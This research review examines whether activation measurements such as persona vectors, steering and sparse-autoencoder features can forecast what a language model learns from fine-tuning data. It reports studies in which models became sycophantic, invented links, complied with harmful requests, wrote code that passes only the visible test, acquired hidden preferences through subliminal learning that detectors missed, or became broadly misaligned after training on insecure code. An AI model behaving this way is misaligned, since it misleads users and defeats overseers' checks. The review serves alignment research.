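Step 4, which researchers call steering, gives persona vectors an advantage over linear probes because it shows that the direction affects behaviour as well as carrying information. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that these directions form early in pre-training and still steer the model after later training.

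To forecast the effect of a dataset, researchers compare each training response with the one the original model would have given to the same prompt:

forecast shift = average of [a(training response) − a(model's own response)] · v,

where a is the activation for a response. The result is positive if the training responses lie further along the trait direction than the model's own. The subtraction matters because a dataset of polite answers won't do much to a model that is already just as polite.

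Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, applied a similar method to the preference data for Olmo 3 7B, an open model. They subtracted the rejected response from the preferred one and forecast how training would change the priority the model gave to many values. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. However, most of the change came from the model refusing fewer requests. Many values rise or fall with refusal, so a method that detects only that the dataset discourages refusing can rank them fairly well.

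The same researchers tested more models and datasets in *Where Do LLM Values Come From* and described the results as "somewhat inconclusive". Most forecasts were better than chance, but for supervised fine-tuning, a baseline that compared text embeddings, without looking inside the model being trained, did better than activations. Activations did better for preference training and for a dataset of buggy code. The embeddings of the buggy code reflected only ordinary programming text, and the baseline did not predict that training would weaken some safety-related values.

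One failure shows why the formula should include the model's own response. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the preferred responses are safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that training would make the model safer. Training instead made it less safe. Even the preferred responses were much less safe than what the model would have written itself, and the preference version of the method doesn't make that comparison.

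The researchers also swapped the preferred and rejected responses in one dataset, which reverses the direction of the forecast but not its size. Training on the swapped data, which favoured refusing, changed the model more than training on the original data did. They concluded that it was easier to make this model safer than to undo its existing safety training. A forecast based only on differences between responses doesn't account for this difference in difficulty.

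Forecasting a single trait is also difficult because a trait vector may include something generic that most datasets share, so a positive score for honesty doesn't by itself mean that honesty will increase. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking many values against one another. They note that Chen and colleagues instead compared many datasets on one trait, which requires first training the model on some datasets to learn their effects. Used that way, persona vectors extend the results of earlier training runs to a new dataset but don't replace those runs.

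### Adding the dataset to the model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, skip the trait vector and add a summary of the whole dataset to the original model:

1. Run each training example through the model and record the activation at its last token, at every layer.
2. Average these over the dataset's n examples: h = (1/n) Σ hᵢ.
3. While the model answers a test question, replace each activation a with a + αh, where α is a scaling coefficient.
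4. Count how often the behaviour of interest appears in the answers.

Researchers tested this on data with a hidden preference. Models instructed to love pandas, Ronald Reagan, New York City or the UK had generated the examples, and people and language models had removed anything that seemed related to the preference. The panda data consisted of number sequences. A model fine-tuned on such data can still acquire the preference, an effect called subliminal learning. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o, even when told to look for hidden signals, detected the preferences.

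The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each subject when asked for its favourite animal, leader or place.

| Subject | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are close. The Reagan forecast gets the direction right but greatly underestimates the preference, which became almost total after training. The New York City forecast gets the direction wrong, since the actual figure fell. It also fell, to 0.8%, after training on comparable data *without* the hidden preference, so the fall was apparently a side effect of fine-tuning. The method may have detected the hidden preference correctly and still failed to forecast what the trained model would do.

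The forecasts also depend on the coefficient α. Wang and colleagues tried values between 0 and 8 and reported "the best result". If that means the result closest to the trained model's behaviour, nobody could have chosen the value before training. An appendix describes a rule that a developer could apply in advance, which is to use the value that brings out the behaviour most while the model still writes coherently. But a value of 0 leaves the model unchanged, so this rule can never forecast a decrease, and under it the New York City forecast was bound to be wrong.

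For Reagan, with h averaged over 64 examples, the forecast was 17.4% at α = 1, 19.6% at α = 2 and 10.8% at α = 3, all far below 98.4%. By α = 3, the added vector was disrupting the model's text. A fair test would choose α using some datasets and then use it to forecast the results of others.

The safety tests have a similar problem. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe responses to 40.8% of adversarial prompts. Fine-tuning on one harmless instruction dataset raised this to 41.9%, and fine-tuning on another raised it to 44.9%. The forecasts were 47.3% and 52.1%. The method ranked the two datasets correctly, but a forecast of no change would have been closer both times. For the first dataset, subtracting twice the average activation raised the unsafe rate to 48.0%, about as much as adding it did, so the increase is weak evidence of what that dataset teaches.

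The method took about 450 seconds of computing time on Qwen3-14B, compared with 1,700–2,500 seconds for fine-tuning. A developer could use the same 450 seconds for a pilot run with part of the data, which would be a stronger baseline than a keyword search.

### Why adding a vector can imitate training

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain why this approach works. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, had it write number sequences, and fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on those numbers. The instruction shifted the teacher's activations in one direction, and training shifted the student's in nearly the same direction. When the researchers undid the student's shift along that direction, more than half of its acquired preference for the animal disappeared.

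They then tried to predict which of 16 animals a student would learn to prefer. They added each teacher's vector to the original model and counted how often it named the animal. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the strongest effect of steering and the students' later preferences was 0.752. Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't learn to prefer them. Peacocks were an exception, because steering worked but students learned the preference only after ten passes through the data instead of two.

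This vector isolates the trait better than Wang and colleagues' average, because it compares the same prompts with and without the instruction. But a developer looking for an unknown bias wouldn't have the instruction. The outcome also depends on how the student is trained. Students picked up the teacher's vector when trained with Adam, a standard algorithm that scales each parameter's updates separately, but not with plain gradient descent. The preference carried over only in low-rank training, which adjusts a small set of added parameters. A forecaster who knew the model and the data but not these training details could have been wrong.

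The animals that failed to transfer were apparently ones the model represented only weakly. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, found that learning also depended on what a model already contained, though they did not measure activations. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for the identifier codes of 800 medical terms, 50 times each. During fine-tuning, the model took an average of 2.9 passes through the data to learn a code it had produced at least once, and 11.4 passes to learn the others. Repeated sampling is therefore another low-compute baseline for activation-based measurements, at least for facts a model can state.

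### Forecasting the side effects of one value

Training a model on one value can change others. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that training models to be warmer makes them more sycophantic and less accurate. To measure such effects, they drew 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as pointing out obvious flaws despite social pressure to agree. They trained separate copies of four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on each of 49 values, once with preference pairs and once with example answers. They then tested every copy on all 66 values, using about 11,000 scenarios in which two values conflict.

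If a is how closely a model followed the second value before training on the first, and a′ is how closely it did so afterwards, the effect is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a) / a otherwise.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the remaining gap, so G is 0.25. A fall from 0.6 to 0.45 gives −0.25.

To make their forecast, they computed a vector for each value in the original model and measured how closely each pair of vectors pointed in the same direction. The more similar the vectors, the more training on one value should strengthen the other. The table compares this forecast with other predictors, including a pilot-style one that uses results from one set of trained models to predict another's.

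| Predictor | Rank correlation with actual effects |
|---|---|
| Similarity of the values' written descriptions | 0.05 |
| Similarity of activation-based vectors (best methods) | 0.45 |
| Results from another base model, other training method | 0.58 to 0.68 |
| Results from another base model, same training method | 0.87 to 0.94 |

Activations clearly contain information that the descriptions lack. Embeddings of example responses also did much better than embeddings of descriptions, though not as well as activations, so part of the gain came from using examples of behaviour. Still, a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank.

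The best score any similarity measure could have achieved was 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions. The effects of training may not be. For example, training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty. Pilot results can differ by direction, so they can exceed 0.89.

Liu and colleagues present the agreement between trained models as evidence that different models organise values in similar ways. The agreement also shows how well pilot runs would have predicted the effects of training. For example, the effects of preference training on Olmo 7B correlated at 0.93 with its effects on Olmo 32B. Even models trained by a different method gave better predictions than the vectors. The vectors' advantage is that a developer can compare thousands of pairs of values without training a model for each pair.

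Activations can also help forecast the effect of training on a combination of values. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated one of the values into a conversation and checked whether the model returned to the values it was trained on. Models held to their values more firmly when the vectors for the six values were similar, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions was not a significant predictor.

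The researchers computed the vectors from responses written for the purpose, not from the training data. When they used the actual preference pairs instead, forecasts from persona vectors improved only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. Forecasts from a related method, which uses gradients to estimate how training would push the activations, got worse. The forecasts therefore depend mostly on knowing which value the developer *intends* to teach. Given a dataset meant to teach truthfulness, the method would forecast the side effects of becoming more truthful, but it would not check whether the dataset teaches agreement with the rater instead.

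### Finding traits that nobody named

All the methods so far require naming the trait in advance. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) start from the preference data instead. Before training, they run the preferred and rejected responses through the model, use a sparse autoencoder to break its activations into separate concepts, and test which concepts are significantly more active in one set of responses than in the other. They expect training to strengthen or weaken these concepts.

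Their reasoning starts from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The ideal trained model gives a response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π₀ is the original model's probability, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward is a sum of scores for separate concepts, training makes a response more likely for each rewarded concept it contains, including concepts that nobody meant to reward.

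Bhalla and colleagues work at Goodfire, which sells tools for this kind of analysis. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that its forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in what models learned. That is far above the other methods' results, but the results aren't directly comparable. Goodfire's forecasts cover concepts found in the preference data, while Liu and colleagues forecast effects on values outside the training set. Goodfire also recalculates each signal on two halves of the dataset and flags those that change sign as likely noise.

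Goodfire mainly studied Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the Olmo models. Training on it made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ai2, the organisation that released Olmo and its training data, says Goodfire traced a loss of safety to individual preference examples. Many of them used a fictional setting to justify the request.

Another cluster of examples contained requests for resources on sensitive topics. The trained model gave many more links, almost all of them invented. Goodfire describes this as learning "what helpfulness looks like to a rater". Feedback for truthfulness could also teach this kind of proxy.

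The researchers expected sycophancy to increase overall, but their tests showed almost no change. It had increased only for nonsensical or pseudo-profound questions about physics, which the trained model answered with praise for the user. A forecast of "more sycophancy" would have looked wrong on an ordinary test, even though predicting "no change" would have missed a real problem. Forecasters therefore need to specify which kinds of prompt their forecast covers.

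To check the method against a known answer, Goodfire planted references to goblins in some training responses. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half its responses, even in unrelated contexts, and the method identified the cause. But goblins are a distinctive concept that has little to do with a good answer. Truth and the rater's beliefs usually appear together, which makes them much harder to tell apart.

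### Two concepts behind the same labels

For the six ratings about Paris, spiders and Tokyo, a method that measures shifts along trait directions would probably forecast increases in both truthfulness and agreement. Both forecasts could be right on ordinary questions, but they aren't enough to predict which answer the model will give to the separating question about the brain.

A larger shift along one direction doesn't show that the model will learn that concept. Suppose the good answers lie 2 units further than the bad ones along a truth direction and 3 units further along a belief direction. The model may still learn truth, because the sizes depend on the examples used to find each direction, and the directions may overlap. Description lengths are easier to compare because both are in bits.

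Forecasts based on average activations are also insensitive to rare examples, even when those examples determine what the model learns. Clymer and colleagues often reversed what a reward model learned by replacing 6 of its 650 training examples. Such a replacement moves the dataset's average activation by less than 1% of the difference between the old and new examples, so the forecast would hardly change. *Where Do LLM Values Come From* reports that 1% of a dataset gave much the same forecasts as all of it. A small sample is convenient when a trait is spread evenly through the data, but a forecast that stable will barely change after adding a few examples that distinguish the intended concept from the proxy.

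Liu and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing competing concepts, since its test scenarios set one value against another. Some preference pairs in the training data also fit several values, but the researchers assigned each pair to only one, so part of the spread from one value to another may come from labels that fit both. But they didn't vary this overlap, and they forecast how much each value changes, not which one explains the labels.

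Researchers could use existing tools to test whether activations forecast which of two correlated concepts a dataset will teach. They would build a dataset in which the concepts always agree, then add its average activation to the original model's activations, as Wang and colleagues did, with the scaling factor α chosen on other datasets. They would ask the altered model questions on which the concepts disagree and record which concept it follows. They would then fine-tune the original model on the dataset and check whether it follows the same concept. Comparing the forecast with the result of a small pilot run on the same data would show whether the activations provide information that the pilot run doesn't.

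## Does a measurement made before training still hold once training starts?

A measurement made before training can predict part of what a model will learn. But training can change the measured features, and models from identical training runs sometimes learn different rules. A feature may also predict the outcome without causing it, and a result from one model may not hold for a model with more pre-training.

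### Reusing old features or learning new ones

In what researchers call lazy learning, a network fits new labels by reweighting the features already in its activations, leaving the activations almost unchanged. In rich learning, the network changes the activations themselves, strengthening some features and building others. A linear probe on a pre-trained model measures the features available to lazy learning. If training is rich, the probe's result can be misleading, as it partly was when fine-tuning on weak labels made correct answers easier to read from a model's activations.

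*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) works out when each kind of learning occurs in a very simple network. The network multiplies each input feature by a first-layer weight w and an output weight v, so its reliance on that feature is β = v × w. (The full version has separate paths for positive and negative effects.) The network learns one task, has its output weights reset, and then learns a second task. It reaches the solution with the lowest total penalty among those that fit the second task's data exactly. The table gives the penalty in three extreme cases, where b is how heavily the network relied on the feature after the first task.

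| Kind of fine-tuning | Penalty for each feature | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, dependent on pre-training | β² divided by the size of b | Favours features that pre-training made strong |
| Lazy, independent of pre-training | β² | Spreads reliance across features, whatever their earlier role |
| Rich, independent of pre-training | The size of β | Concentrates on a few features, whatever their earlier role |

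Suppose features A and B always agree in the fine-tuning data, as truth and the rater's agreement do in the six ratings, and the pre-trained network relies on A four times as heavily as on B. To fit the labels, its reliance on the two must add up to 1. In the first case, the penalty is lowest when the reliance is 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, so the network will follow A when they disagree. In the second case, the penalty is lowest at 0.5 each, so the network favors neither. In the third, every split has the same penalty, so the features' strength in pre-training doesn't determine which one the network will follow. A forecaster who found before training that A was stronger could rely on that finding only in the first case.

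The size of the initial weights determines which case applies. Large weights throughout the network at the start of pre-training, or large output weights after the reset, make fine-tuning lazy and independent of pre-training. If the weights are small overall, the network reuses its features when the first-layer weights are large relative to those in other layers, and rich learning occurs when they are relatively small. Intermediate settings produce some of both, but Anguita and colleagues prove that no setting combines the strongest dependence on pre-training with the strongest preference for a few features.

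In this network, the balance between layers affects how the weights represent the function learned in pre-training, but not the function itself. Two networks can therefore behave identically before fine-tuning, then learn different things from the same data.

The researchers also tested the idea on ResNet-18, an image classifier. They pre-trained it on 98 of the 100 classes in an image collection and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this with 50 random choices of classes. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers improved performance after fine-tuning. The network's activations also came to vary along fewer dimensions while staying aligned with the pre-trained ones, as the theory predicts when a network both reuses and refines its features. But they didn't control how much the tasks overlapped, and their transformer experiments covered modular arithmetic, not language.

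A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by briefly training the whole model on each concept, as Lovering and colleagues did. The original activations may also indicate how training will change them. Zhang and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifted activations in similar directions on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The shifts were more similar where the activations for the two sets of prompts had overlapped more before fine-tuning, at least at the prompt's last token.

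### Changing the outcome without changing the labels

If ease of extraction affects what a model learns, making a concept easier or harder to extract should change the outcome even when the labels stay the same. One way to test this is to remove a concept's direction from the activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model cannot use it to fit the labels. If another concept also fits the labels, the model should learn that one instead. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) developed a method of this kind.

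Such a test depends on finding the right direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that removing a fine-tuned model's own misalignment direction made it less misaligned, but removing a direction taken from another copy of the same base model, fine-tuned on insecure code, made it more misaligned. A direction found with one dataset may therefore have a different effect in a model trained on another dataset.

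Researchers can also change the training prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, with each answer rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. In some runs, they instructed the model in the training prompts to show one of these traits, then left out the instruction when they tested the model on general conversation.

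| Instruction during training | Spanish in the test? | Capitals in the test? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| "You always speak in Spanish." | Almost never | Often |
| "You always capitalize your responses." | Yes | Almost never |

The training answers were the same in every row, so the labels alone didn't determine which traits the model learned. But the effect seems backwards, since the instruction made Spanish more prominent in training and the model learned it less. By contrast, when Burns and colleagues put a weak supervisor's verdict in the prompt, the student learned to repeat the verdict.

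Both results make sense if a model uses whatever already helps it predict the labels. Burns and colleagues' students had learned to follow the verdict in the prompt, and the test prompts still included one. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the instruction already led the model to predict Spanish, and the test prompts omitted that instruction. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less error to correct and changes the model's general behaviour less. In terms of description length, labels that the model already predicts take few bits to encode and leave little to learn.

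The instruction has to describe the trait. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code. Another prompt, worded much like a successful one but with no mention of flawed code, did not.

Another experiment changed what certain prompts meant to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by first training it to answer in capitals when the prompt named it Alice and in Spanish when the prompt named it Bob. In a second round of fine-tuning, prompts that relied on these associations suppressed the corresponding trait, which they had not done before the model learned the associations. This is fairly good evidence that what the model had learned beforehand caused the difference.

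A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tested a case closer to feedback on truthfulness. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2B on greatest common divisor problems in which the user proposed a solution. The user's solution was always correct, and the training response praised the user, agreed and then solved the problem. Agreement and correctness therefore coincided in every example, and the trained model became more likely to confirm wrong solutions.

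Most training prompts that asserted the user was correct reduced this sycophancy, including on other tasks, but most also slightly reduced accuracy on the divisor problems. The wording mattered a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

Before training, Wichers and colleagues also measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour in the original model. They then compared this with how well the instruction suppressed the behaviour when they used it in training.

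| Unwanted behaviour | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B | 0.90 |
| Writing toxic replies | Qwen 2 7B | 0.69 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong solution | Gemma 2B | 0.57 |
| Writing code that passes only the visible test | Mixtral | 0.57 |

The measurement failed in a fifth case, where a Qwen model without instruction training learned to write code only for the visible test. None of the instructions brought out this behaviour before training, yet several suppressed it when used during training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports a similar problem with emergent misalignment. The prompts often failed to elicit the trait, possibly because the original model refused harmful requests.

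These experiments support the general claim that what a model can already do with a prompt affects what it learns from the labels. They are weaker evidence about relative extractability, because an instruction changes the requested behavior as well as how prominent a concept is. The suppressed trait can also return. Tan and colleagues' inoculated models still gave misaligned answers to general questions when the test prompt included "You write insecure code", a sentence that had not appeared in training.

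A measurement can be useful for forecasting even if it doesn't identify a cause. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, or had neither property, so a model could classify the strings correctly by checking either one. A string such as "())(" separates the two rules, because it has equal numbers of each parenthesis but is improperly nested.

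The researchers also examined attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of a text a transformer draws on at each step. In some models, attention distinguished the places where the nesting broke down in ordinary strings, and those models usually applied the nesting rule to the separating strings. But when the researchers disabled one common version of this attention pattern, the models followed the nesting rule more often, even though the pattern's presence had predicted that they would follow it.

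Such a pattern can help a forecaster even if it doesn't cause what the model learns, but a developer who wants to change what the model learns needs to find a cause. Li and colleagues examined the internals of models they had already trained. They showed that internal signs can predict a model's rule, but they did not show that anyone can detect those signs before training.

Their experiment also showed that a list of candidate concepts limited to rules that fit the training data can miss a rule that models use. Some models judged the separating strings only by their first symbol. That rule gives the wrong answer for half of the negative training examples, but these models were at least 99% accurate on ordinary strings, so they must have judged those some other way.

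### Different rules from identical data

Chance can also decide which rule a model learns. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same sentence pairs in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier differed between runs. On ordinary test pairs, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Every run used the same pre-trained model and dataset, so no measurement of them could have predicted the difference.

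Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for the reason in the models' weights. They blended pairs of models by averaging their weights in different proportions, then measured each blend's error on ordinary examples. Blends had low error when both models relied heavily on shared words or when both relied on them little. Blends of one model from each group often had higher error. The two groups seem to occupy separate regions of low error, and a model would have to get worse before it could move from one to the other.

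Juneja and colleagues found similar groups in a paraphrase task and a grammar task. In the paraphrase task, some models near the boundary changed groups during fine-tuning, but those near the centre of a group became more settled in it. They conclude that the early part of a run can indicate which rule the finished model will follow. An early check could therefore correct a forecast made before training, though the run would have to be started first.

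The training data can determine how likely a model is to learn one rule rather than another. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. The question examples fitted two rules, moving the main auxiliary verb or moving whichever auxiliary came first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

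The researchers also trained the models to copy statements, and varied which statements they used. When none of the statements had a clause interrupting the main clause, as "who doesn't sing" does here, all 50 runs failed to learn the main-verb rule. When nearly all of the statements had one, most runs learned the rule. With some mixtures, some of the stable runs scored 100% on examples that separate the rules and the rest scored 0%, while other runs kept fluctuating between the rules.

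A forecast should therefore give the probability that a run will learn the proxy. If 70 of 100 runs learn the proxy and 30 learn the intended concept, a forecast of 70% gives a developer the actual risk. Predicting that the model will learn the proxy would be wrong for 30 of the runs, and predicting 30% accuracy on separating examples would match the average but not any single run.

Researchers can score such forecasts in bits, as they do for description length, using a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If models learn the proxy in 70% of runs, a forecaster who always says 70% averages about 0.88 bits per run, and one who always says 99% averages about 2.0. Pilot runs also need repeating because results vary between runs. If models learn the proxy in 7 of 10 pilots, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 35% to 93%.

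It is less clear how much chance matters in large models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares models pre-trained from different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. The models' next-word predictions diverged early in pre-training. Larger models later converged again, but the smallest never did. However, McCoy and colleagues' models also agreed on most ordinary examples, so general agreement is only weak evidence that models will agree on examples that separate the concept from the proxy.

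Zhang and colleagues found that none of their learning-rate schedules clearly produced a better-behaved solution in a 32-billion-parameter model, which is some evidence of stability. But in *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found outliers among 50 pre-training runs of models with up to 410 million parameters. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between seeds was roughly twice the benchmark's sampling error of 3.4 percentage points. Such variation can make a forecast appear to fail or succeed.

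### Preferences that appear late in pre-training

A model can detect a feature long before it tends to use it. *Learning Which Features Matter* pre-trained 12 RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, trained on about 30 billion. It then fine-tuned all 13 on 20 tasks that each paired a grammatical feature with a superficial one. In one task, the sentences labeled positive were those whose main verb ended in "-ing", and they were also the only ones that contained "the".

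When the researchers trained the models on each feature alone, most detected both grammatical and superficial features almost perfectly, though models pre-trained on fewer than 100 million words struggled with two of the grammatical ones. But on fully ambiguous data, only the public version often chose the grammatical feature, and it still chose the superficial one much of the time. The researchers then replaced up to 1% of the training data with separating examples that supported the grammatical feature.

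| Words of pre-training | Share of separating examples at which the preference switched |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not fully switched at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Partly switched with none |

A forecaster therefore can't tell from near-perfect detection of both features which one a model will use, though description length might predict it. The model's choice also depended on the competing feature. Most models preferred grammar to sentence length even without examples that separated the two, but strongly preferred capitalisation to grammar.

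The trend in RoBERTa is encouraging because the intended features were grammatical, and grammar helps a model predict text. Knowing what people believe also helps a model predict text, so we can't tell from this result whether more pre-training would favour truth or the rater's beliefs.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* extracted directions for four traits from 17 checkpoints (saved versions) of Olmo 3 7B to track how representations change. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, yet they could already steer the finished chat model. Directions from later checkpoints generally had stronger effects.

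The traits developed at different rates. The direction for evil behaviour reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens (words or word fragments), while the humour direction barely worked by the end. A trait's content could also change. As pre-training went on, fewer of the sycophantic responses avoided directly challenging a problematic view, though this decline did not appear in a second model, Apertus 8B. A "sycophancy direction" can therefore represent somewhat different behaviour at different checkpoints.

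These findings also partly address the worry that training replaces the features researchers measured, because the directions persisted through several stages of later training. But the model's preference between two concepts can change even if the directions persist. It is safest to measure the exact model that will receive the feedback. If that model doesn't exist yet, measurements from a series of model sizes or checkpoints at least show whether the preference is stable.

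### When the model produces its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers become the training data, so a forecaster can't count all the separating examples in advance. The formula for the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r / β), which shows how much the mixture of answers could change. If 1% of a model's answers are agreeable falsehoods, and the reward model scores them higher than the rest by a fixed amount, they will make up more than 1% of the ideal trained model's answers.

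| Reward advantage | Share of agreeable falsehoods after training |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 2β | 7% |
| 5β | 60% |

At 60%, a measurement based on the original model's answers would no longer describe the current mixture. If developers collect new ratings, those answers become evidence for truth if the raters recognise the falsehoods, and for the proxy if they don't. Chance may also matter more, because the model can't be rewarded for an answer it never tries.

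The available experiments only partly answer this question. Cruz and colleagues found that relative extractability predicted outcomes under reinforcement learning, but they used GPT-2, simple cues and a fixed set of prompt types. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites studies in which reinforcement learning caused emergent misalignment, so methods other than supervised fine-tuning can also have broad side effects. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards only slightly reduced the effect of persona vectors, and most of the reduction for evil and sycophancy came from the preference training before it. But the researchers measured how strongly the vectors steered the model, not which of two competing concepts it had learned.

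Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation only with supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, they propose sampling each answer with the ordinary prompt and then training on it with the inoculation prompt. If this worked, developers who forecast that a model will learn the proxy could respond without changing the reward.

A forecaster can also repeat the measurements during training, using the model's latest answers to estimate how often truth and agreement now differ and how easily the model can extract each. Each repeat needs new, correctly labeled examples where the two differ, and these will be harder to get if training has made the model's false answers more convincing.
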